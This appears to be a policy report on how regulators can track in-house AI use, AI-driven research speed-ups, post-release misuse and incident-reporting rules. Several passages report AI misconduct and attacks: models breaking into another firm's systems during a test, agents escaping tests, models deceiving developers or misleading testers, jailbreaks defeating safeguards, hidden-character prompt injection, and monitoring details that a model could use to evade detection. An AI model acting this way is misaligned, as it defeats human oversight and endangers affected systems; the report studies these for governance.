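**Only the company knows which models it is using internally.** Kwon and Casper expect EU officials to receive mainly the developer's general safety framework for a model that stays in-house, because the detailed model report is due only when the model goes on the market. California has no register of the companies its law covers. New York requires large developers to file a statement with its Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. Officials there can therefore identify the companies, but they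 don't know which models those companies are using.

Powers to demand documents do not solve this problem. Under the federal bill, the Department of Energy could request a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know that the developer had a model worth asking about.

New York's March 2026 amendment does not seem to have closed these gaps, since Charnock and colleagues still list quarterly summaries of internal risk among the law's requirements. California's rules on internal use also exclude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, no matter how much work they do inside the company. According to Kaplan, this excludes most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models.

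### What California receives, and what it could ask for

Every three months, large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They can follow another reasonable schedule if they tell the office in writing. The summaries are confidential, which should make companies more willing to be frank.

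An official can learn from a summary whether a company thinks its in-house models could cause a catastrophe. The company does not have to include the test results behind that judgement, its methods or its incident logs, nor does it have to list the models in use, the work they do or the systems they can access. The law gives officials no independent way to check the summary. A company could also start using a new model the day after filing a summary and not mention it until the next one, almost three months later.

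Charnock and colleagues would replace this broad request with 15 specific questions about the capabilities of in-house models, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and how the company governs them. They suggest starting with four that would be useful to outsiders and cost companies little:

- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor for, and what will it do if it sees any?
- How do the abilities of in-house models differ from those of public ones?
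- What safeguards apply to in-house models?
- What proportion of changes to the software that trains frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

The question about how in-house and public models differ would be the most useful to an official looking for unforeseen capabilities. If a company answered that its in-house model was far better at hacking than anything on sale, officials could start warning hospitals and banks before other companies caught up. A Californian summary might not mention the difference, because the company could judge that its safeguards kept the risk below the catastrophic level.

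The proposal also covers public models that staff use for sensitive work, such as writing training code or producing training data. This is sensible because the version staff use may have fewer safeguards than the one customers get. Companies would report after any significant change in how they use these models, and at least every 90 days. Regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details, while the public would get a summary.

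Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a federal requirement in October 2026. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, it would give the federal government more information about how AI is used to develop new models. The requirement would not cover all internal use, but it would be compulsory, whereas companies could adopt the list by Charnock and colleagues voluntarily. Either approach would give officials more information than California's summaries, but the answers would still need checking, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge about their own list.

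### When AI does the research

AI-run research is the hardest kind of internal use for a regulator to follow, because the company's researchers may understand less about where a new ability came from and the next model arrives sooner. Ziosi lists AI-run research among the challenges that California has yet to address.

The closest outside look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try those models itself, according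 to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR took no payment and controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything not already public.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These are tasks with a clear goal and an answer that someone can check. The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's capabilities index:

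| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

Even the lowest of these figures implies some acceleration, but 1.1 and 2.9 would call for very different responses. At twice the old speed, the three months between Californian summaries would contain as much progress as six months used to. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

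It is harder to tell how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR guessed about 80%, while cautioning that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. But companies also use computation to run experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand this as AI made its researchers more productive. The argument uses a simple model of research:

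speed of progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is the amount of research labour, by people or AI, and C is the computation available for experiments. If AI makes labour four times as productive and C stays the same, progress becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. If L and C both double, progress also doubles, but AI's contribution to labour accounts for only part of the gain. Allowing for the extra computation, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. Regulators should therefore ask companies to report how much computation they use for experiments separately from how much they use for training runs.

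Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny says the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between capabilities and safety, before METR reached any conclusion about the split.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the report in late November. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December, broadly agreeing with METR's conclusions but declining to give the committee the unredacted version. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

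Private documents can contain important information that is missing from public ones, even when the public ones are accurate. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. An official who read only the public report would not have known how close the company was to a twofold speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

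*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions of Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The company must observe or expect overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Just afterwards, on 6 November, Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, judged that the company seemed to have crossed it already.

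On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Letting expectations count toward the threshold is a good way to get early warning, but outsiders can't check them, and a company has some freedom to choose when it starts to expect something. Regulators could ask for the company's forecast when it is made, then compare it with what happens.

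### Measuring how much research AI does

Regulators could also ask companies to regularly report figures on AI-run research. Four indicators seem especially useful, but each can mislead even if the company is honest. A company that wants to look less automated can also distort all of them.

| Indicator | How it can mislead | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research work done by AI | Code is easy to count, but deciding what to try may matter more | Count work as human if an employee edited any of it |
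| Computation given to AI-run research | A more efficient model can do more work with less computation | Label research as product development |
| Time from idea to result | Staff may be testing easier ideas, or more bad ones | Start the clock when someone first mentions an idea, so that waiting hides the gain |
| Human review time per change | Shorter reviews could mean better tools or less care | Record the time a change was open on a screen, whether or not anyone read it |

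The share of work done by AI becomes hard to interpret as it approaches 100%. Amodei reported in 2025 that AI was writing about 90% of Anthropic's code, as Kwon and Casper note. A rise from 90% to 99% would look small, but it would cut the share written by people from 10% to 1%. Regulators would do better to track the share of work done by people.

Faster coding also doesn't speed up research by the same amount. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, makes this argument, though some colleagues disagree with Kwa's analysis. If coding takes a share s of the time in a research project, and AI makes it k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by:

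1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes 12 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would at most double the project's speed, unless researchers changed how they worked. They may well do so. One Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas.

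Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report the share of internal computation that goes to in-house models, averaged over the month before publication. A company could lower the reported figure by running its largest projects in the other two months of the quarter. An average over the whole quarter would prevent this.

Figures on human review can also mislead. If an engineer approves 200 changes in an eight-hour day, each gets an average of 2.4 minutes. The company could truthfully report that a human had reviewed every change, even though the engineer could not have understood most of them. Regulators could ask how many changes reviewers reject, and occasionally have the company insert a deliberate mistake to see whether anyone notices.

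Staff surveys are a poor substitute for these figures. According to Brinsa, employees in informal polls at Anthropic in October estimated that the best in-house model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR, however, estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. METR still agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since.

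Controlled experiments have problems too. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an attempt to measure how much AI speeds up software developers by comparing tasks done with and without it. The results became unreliable because developers kept the tasks best suited to AI out of the trial. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure by testing the models themselves.

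Regulators can learn more from these indicators by comparing them with how fast the company's models are improving. If AI is doing more of the work and running more experiments but the models are not improving any faster, much of that research probably has little value. If the models are improving much faster but none of the indicators has changed, the company may be miscounting, or may have found a better method that it has not reported. Regulators should set the definitions in advance and ask for monthly figures, since a company can more easily hide a change in an annual average.

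### What disclosure would cost

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep much of this information secret. How a company divides its computation can reveal its research strategy, and the start of a large training run can reveal a product long before its release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish broad summaries and give the sensitive figures to regulators. A company could also report changes relative to a base month, so that officials could see that its computation for AI-run research had doubled without learning how many chips it had.

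Disclosure could also speed up other developers, which is Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions. Competitors might copy a method that works, or see a company shifting computing power to AI-run research and feel pressure to do the same. This is a strong reason not to publish the details, especially for a regulator worried about the speed of progress, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator that can keep them secret.

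Companies' filings would be difficult to keep secret. A regulator that held them for every leading company would be an obvious target for foreign spies, because the filings would show which unreleased models existed, what they could do and how the companies monitored them. A model that obtained a description of the monitoring could also use it to evade detection. Kwon and Casper point out that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle sensitive information, so governments have examples to follow. Until an AI regulator has comparable security, it should read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises and keep only its own conclusions.

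The paperwork is probably a smaller problem. Charnock and colleagues expect compiling the first inventory of in-house models to be most of the work, since leading developers already produce most of the test results and safety documents needed for later reports. They did not estimate how much staff time the reporting would take. Reports could also be short when little had changed, leaving officials more time for the important ones.

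Confidential reporting also hinders scientific progress. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of measuring these risks is too young for anyone to develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. METR's assessment supports this view. Tadepalli could challenge the 80% estimate because METR had published it, but could not test the challenge against the evidence that Anthropic had redacted. A reasonable compromise would be for companies to give regulators the full evidence immediately and publish most of it after a year or so, when it would be less useful to competitors. Training methods that still gave a company an advantage might have to stay secret for longer.

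## Watching how models are used after release

After release, a model has far more users than it had inside the company, and they come across abilities that its developer missed. But each user sees only a small part of what the model does, and few have any reason to report what they find to a regulator.

### What use reveals that tests miss

An AI system that works well in its developer's office can fail when other people use it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, choosing the stock and setting the prices. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts. Months later, with better models and a second AI acting as chief executive, the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system was then tried at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than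 $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. No one was in danger, but Anthropic could not have learned from its own staff how the system would behave when a newsroom tried to exploit it.

Some dangers come from what people build around a model. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that in June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Testers who only questioned one of those models would not have found this danger, because it also depends on the program that carries the model from machine to machine.

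Agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can also cause problems together that none would cause alone. Suppose a hundred hospitals use purchasing agents, and each agent orders extra stock when supplies run low. Each hospital's records would show only a reasonable order, but together the orders would turn a small shortage into a large one.

Skilled users can also get more out of a model than its makers did. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In October, Ament, Edelman and Barry reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026) that the model could study security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users, work out which flaws they repaired, and build a working attack for about $1,000. The researchers knew that the delay between publishing and delivering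 fixes was a weak point in how software makers release them, and they tested the model on it.

### Who can see what

Information about how people use a model is scattered among many observers.

| Observer | Information available | Information usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests and answers on its own service | What people do with the answers, and use on other companies' machines |
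| Cloud host | Accounts, computing use, errors and outages | Why a customer wants the model |
| Company building on the model | The job, tools and permissions it gave the model | How the model behaves for other companies |
| User | Whether the result was right, strange or harmful | Whether the same thing has happened to anyone else |
| Outside researcher | What the model can do when an expert pushes it | How often people really use it that way |
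| Public incident database | Reports about many companies' systems | Anything that nobody noticed or made public |

Suppose a criminal asks one company's model to explain a program, asks another company's model to look for flaws in it, and has an open-weight model on a rented server write the attack. Each company sees a question that programmers ask every day. The cloud host sees a customer renting chips, and the victim sees a break-in with no sign that AI was involved. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that no single organisation can see every sign of harm, so detection has to draw on several organisations.

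Outside researchers have had the quickest effect on governments. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon got around the safeguards on Anthropic's public model Fable and exposed the hacking ability of the Mythos model underneath. The American government then temporarily imposed export controls on both. Public databases work more slowly. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs one that searches reputable news media for reports of harm. The AI Incident Database also accepts submissions from the public, and encourages them by ranking contributors on a leaderboard. These databases cover many companies, but they record an event only after someone has noticed it and connected it with AI.

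### How providers screen and review use

Sidhu and colleagues describe how developers screen use in several layers. Fast filters check requests and answers for harmful content in real time. Slower, more thorough software re-examines whatever the filters flag. Other programs periodically search the accumulated records for problems that the fast filters cannot detect.

Providers need several layers of filtering because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a service handles a billion requests a day and one in a million, or 1,000, is dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones will produce 950 correct alarms and about a million false ones. If a second layer keeps 90% of the correct alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 10,900 alarms remain, of which 855 are correct. At five minutes each, checking them would occupy more than 110 people working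 eight-hour days, and over 90% of what they read would be harmless. Making the filters less sensitive would reduce this work, but the provider would miss more dangerous requests.

Developers design filters to catch harms they already know about, so a new kind of danger can pass through undetected. Searching usage records later is more promising for finding unforeseen capabilities. Once somebody discovers a new technique, the developer can check the records to see who used it first and how often. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another AI company's systems during a badly contained security test. Matias and Zhang report that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had discovered or disclosed before. These incidents happened in testing, but developers should also find much more in records of customers' use once they know what to look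 for.

A company can only look back through records it has kept, but keeping them puts users' privacy at risk. A company that deletes conversations after 30 days can't investigate a technique that comes to light after 60, while one that keeps them for years holds a huge store of medical questions, business plans and confessions. Removing names only partly protects privacy, because researchers have developed attacks that work out whose data it is. A reasonable compromise would be to keep flagged conversations longer than ordinary ones, and to keep only counts and general descriptions of the rest. Regulators would normally need only the counts.

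### The incidents that people report first

People still notice many failures that automated monitors miss. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024 to compare hundreds of thousands of incidents involving generative AI with an equal number from other cloud services. Engineers, customers and other people reported 38.3% of the AI incidents and 13.7% of the others, and monitors reported the rest.

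One reason is that the services were new, and almost half were still in development or preview. Another is that Microsoft had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. One monitor in the study raises an alarm if more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. This works well for a broken server, but it doesn't count a harmful answer as a failure, because the answer arrives on time and without an error message. False alarms also made up 11.0% of the monitors' reports on AI services, compared with 6.6% of reports from people.

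Most of the serious AI incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in detail were slow services or failed installations, and only 14.5% involved bad output from a model or a faulty content filter. The 38.3% figure is therefore not the share of dangerous behaviour that monitors miss. The records come from a single company and end in early 2024, so monitoring has probably improved since. They also leave out anything that neither a person nor a monitor noticed.

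Human reports may help less with dangerous capabilities than they did at Microsoft. Customers complain when a chatbot talks nonsense, but a criminal has no reason to report one that writes a good attack. Still, people can find problems that no one has built a monitor for. In one of the Microsoft cases, the language model could read certain characters that did not appear on the screen, so an attacker could have used them to hide instructions in a user's request. Engineers fixed this by removing the characters. Providers and regulators should make it easy for users to report such oddities, even when nobody has been harmed.

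### How little reaches regulators

The EU has the most developed rules for general-purpose models, but most of the information it receives dates from before release, from the first notice of a large training run to the report on the finished model. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that these documents may be accurate when the AI Office receives them and still miss the most important effects of agents in real use, because those effects depend on tools and permissions the agents acquire later.

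After release, developers have to report serious incidents and update their risk assessments, though periodic reports generally satisfy the duty to update. The office can also hear from whistleblowers, a panel of independent scientists, and companies that build on a model and suspect its developer of breaking the rules. Citizens can complain to national authorities. Officials have strong powers to demand documents and investigate but, as with in-house models, they first need a reason for suspicion, which these channels provide only if somebody outside the office has already spotted the problem.

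Companies that deploy AI systems can see more directly than developers how the systems are used, but the EU requires little of them. They have to monitor a system and suspend its use if serious risks appear, but only if the AI Act classes it as "high-risk". The EU has delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Many companies that make tools for agents, such as software for browsing the web or making payments, fall outside the Act's main categories.

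Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to rely less on one-off reports and more on "ongoing visibility" into how agents behave in practice. They also suggest pooling the information that companies already collect under the Act in the AI Office or another central body, but they do not specify which information to pool. In a modest version, large providers would send monthly counts of the misuse they detect, by type, with a description of any type they had not seen before and a list of new tools that agents can use. Officials could then notice when a new kind of misuse appeared at several companies in the same month, without reading anyone's conversations.

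Without more staff, the AI Office would leave most of these continuous reports unread. It had 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units whose work ranges from robotics to compliance. Its senior technical staff earn between $52,000 and $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute and far more at leading AI companies. It is also unclear where the office will get the computing power to run its own tests.

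### When the developer loses sight for good

When a company publishes a model's weights, it gives up most of the monitoring described above. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters or withdraw the model. People can copy the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model on private machines. The developer can still see use on its own service, but people who want to hide what they are doing will run the model elsewhere.

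Safeguards built into a model are weak protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused the institute's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but anyone can download the model and check their results.

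A developer can instead try to leave the dangerous skill out. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it put on its own service on 23 October 2026 and published as weights on 4 November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. It then measured the effect on an in-house test of exploiting flaws in real software:

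| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts removed 9.5 of the roughly 57 points gained, so about five-sixths of the improvement in hacking survived. Most of what survived probably came from general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By its own figures it succeeded, since the released model scores below DeepSeek's and the uncut version would have scored above it. Outsiders can repeat the test on the released model but not on the uncut one, which Moonshot has kept private. They also cannot rule out that someone will restore the missing skill by training the model on material about cyberattacks.

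Open weights do have one large advantage for regulators, who can test the model without the developer's consent, as America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with DeepSeek's. The centre published its own assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September, within weeks of the model's release. Officials can therefore find out more about what open models can do than about what closed ones can, but much less about how people use them. Moonshot launched its model 12 days before publishing the weights. It could be useful to require every developer to offer a model on its own service for a few weeks first, so that testers could examine it while the developer could still decide not to publish the weights.

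Defenders also use open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Regulators should count this in favour of openness, though it does not restore their ability to observe misuse.

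### Reports from beyond the frontier developers

In response to New York's new law, Matias and Zhang argue that if developers can't see how people use open models, somebody else has to report it. They argue that the law's compute threshold cannot account for agents, whose risks depend on how much freedom they have, where they work and what tools they can use. By early 2026, people had built hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. About half of the tools that were downloaded were meant for open-ended environments, and most of those could browse the web, control a computer or take similar actions.

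Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reports from the whole supply chain, including the companies that host models and build products from them. They also want common standards for the reports and an easier way to file them, because New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They warn investigators that reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading the people who test them, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this. Reports from hosts and customers are valuable partly because they don't rely on the model's description of its own actions.

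A regulator could be overwhelmed by reports from thousands of small firms about minor errors, such as a chatbot getting an address wrong. Lawmakers could start by requiring reports only from cloud hosts and from companies whose agents handle money, medical care or critical infrastructure, and give everyone else a short voluntary form. Cloud hosts should come first because there are few large ones, and they may be the only companies able to notice that a customer is running an open-weight model on thousands of machines at once. They would still miss anyone who runs a model on their own hardware.

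### Closed models as an early warning

Regulators cannot watch what people do with open models on private machines, but they can often predict what those models will soon be able to do. The strongest closed models have usually come first, with open models matching them some months later. The AI Security Institute calls this gap "preparation time". Officials who learn what the best closed model can do today can roughly forecast the capabilities that anyone will later be able to download without safeguards.

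Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the latest estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. GLM-5.3 scored about as well on Epoch AI's hacking index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In the summer, the AI Security Institute estimated that GLM-5.2, the previous version, was four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on practice networks.

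Lags in general ability tend to be shorter and vary with the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* reports four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers prepare their models for tests they can see. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed and no open model had beaten it.

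These estimates start from the day a closed model becomes public, but officials could start preparing earlier. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and an open model matches it in July. Officials would have six months to prepare if they learned of the model's abilities in January, four if they learned at release, and two if they learned when an outside researcher discovered them in May.

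Regulators and defenders can do a lot in six months. Fasano and colleagues report that after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders in April, the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models. A regulator could arrange similar access for hospitals and water companies, press software makers to deliver fixes as soon as they publish them, and run the tests that the closed model passed on every new open model to see when one has caught up. But a utility may need years to replace its control equipment, so for some hazards the warning will come too late whatever the regulator does.

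The general lag between open and closed models can also mislead officials about a particular hazard. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored close to the best American models on popular benchmarks in July, and Fortune described it as a Mythos-level model that had arrived "months ahead of schedule". Yet its hacking ability was far behind theirs in a British test, The Decoder reported. An open model can also be ahead on a particular skill. By Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If an open model is the first to acquire a dangerous skill, regulators will not have seen that skill in a closed model beforehand.

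The lag may also shrink. The AI Security Institute measured six to ten months for open models released in most of 2025, compared with four to seven for the newer ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can currently manage tasks about 1.74 times as long, so if both trends continued, open models would catch up after t months, where:

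2^(t/3.9 − t/5.5) = 1.74

This gives t ≈ 11 months. Mozilla advocates open models, and such extrapolations have a poor record. In June, Dborin extended a trend line in *Prediction* to forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Epoch AI's average gap for general ability grew from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Developers can also narrow the gap by training their models to imitate stronger ones, and American politicians are looking for ways to stop Chinese companies from doing this. Regulators should probably plan for a four-month gap in hacking ability and not count on a longer one.

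The warning is useless if the closed developer keeps its discovery secret. Anthropic chose to announce what Mythos Preview could do, but another company might say little, for commercial reasons or to avoid restrictions, and officials may never learn of a model that stays in-house. The White House's voluntary reviews help somewhat because they examine certain closed models for hacking risks, though they reportedly did not cover open ones as of August. Requiring developers to tell officials about a dangerous ability as soon as they find it would help more, because defenders would also have the months before release to prepare.

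## What incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast

Developers rarely have to tell officials about a dangerous ability as soon as they find it. The short reporting deadlines apply to incidents, which can be the first sign of an ability that nobody foresaw.

Whether a developer has to report an event depends on legal definitions. Lawmakers wrote most of these before AI systems had started breaking into other companies' computers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus on what an AI incident is. The paper's working definition covers both events that caused harm and near misses, which makes it broader than the definitions in most laws.

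### The rules side by side

Two articles of the EU's AI Act require companies to report "serious incidents". Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, report to a national authority. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report to the AI Office. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic mainly need to follow Article 55 and the code of practice, which gives signatories more detailed instructions.

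California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three laws define identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). No federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agents have broken out of a test, as *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out. But federal agencies have published guidance, and a White House task force has made demands.

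| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Internal testing | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days after the provider becomes aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | National authority | No | No | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
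| EU, Article 55 and code of practice (general-purpose models) | "Serious incidents"; the code includes serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | No | Unclear | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | No | Yes, if the event fits the definition | January 2026 |
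| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No | Yes, if the event fits the definition | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | 72 hours | A state agency | No | Yes, if the event fits the definition | Start of 2027 |
| US federal guidance | Control incident | None binding | NIST, NSA and CISA | Yes | Yes | October 2026, voluntary |
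| White House task force | Incidents involving a company's models | "Immediately" | Federal officials, through a system still under construction | Unclear | Yes, judging by its first case | October 2026, called mandatory |

The possible fines vary widely. California can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, according to the law firm O'Melveny. New York's final law allows up to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original bill, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, 3% would be $900 million. EU member states set the fines for high-risk systems. The task force has not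 named a penalty.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that this version brings key definitions into line with California's but keeps the 72-hour deadline. Summaries written before March 2026 are therefore unreliable. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), for instance, lists a separate New York definition of harm that starts at 100 deaths.

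The rules may change again soon. New York's new office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would displace the incident reporting rules of all three states. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* warns that the version it discusses does not make this displacement depend on the bill's own reporting duties. If a court struck down the federal duties, the state rules would stay displaced, and neither set of rules would require incident reporting.

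### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition that the three states share has four categories:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage) becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
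4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the last category covers events that harm nobody. If foreign spies copied the weights of the most capable model in California and nobody got hurt, for example, the first category would not apply, and SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft. Arnold and Llerena argue that model theft and loss of control should be reportable even without harm.

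Reports under these laws are also very short. In New York, a report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. This would tell an official that something had gone wrong, but probably not what ability the model had shown or how close it had come to doing worse.

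California and New York also accept reports from the public. These could be valuable because victims may notice an attack before the developer does. But victims often can't tell whose model was responsible, or whether a model was involved at all.

### When the AI system is the source

On 16 October 2026, three federal agencies published a definition that depends much less on harm. It appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. The agencies are NIST, the government's standards agency; the NSA, an intelligence agency; and CISA, which works on infrastructure security. The document calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.

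In this guidance, a control incident is an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to define the agents' task or ensure that humans can oversee them. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. Events during development and testing count, whether or not they affect anyone outside the company.

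American law already defines a cybersecurity incident, roughly as an event that endangers information or a computer system, or that breaks the law or a security policy. The agencies classify an event as a control incident if the AI system is the source of the problem and as a cybersecurity incident if information or a computer system is the target, so an event can be both.

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
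|---|---|---|
| An agent with orders to attack a practice network breaks into a real one | Yes | Yes |
| An agent with orders to compare prices spends the company's money | Yes | Probably not |
| A criminal hides instructions in a web page, and an agent obeys them and leaks files | No, because an attacker directed the agent | Yes |

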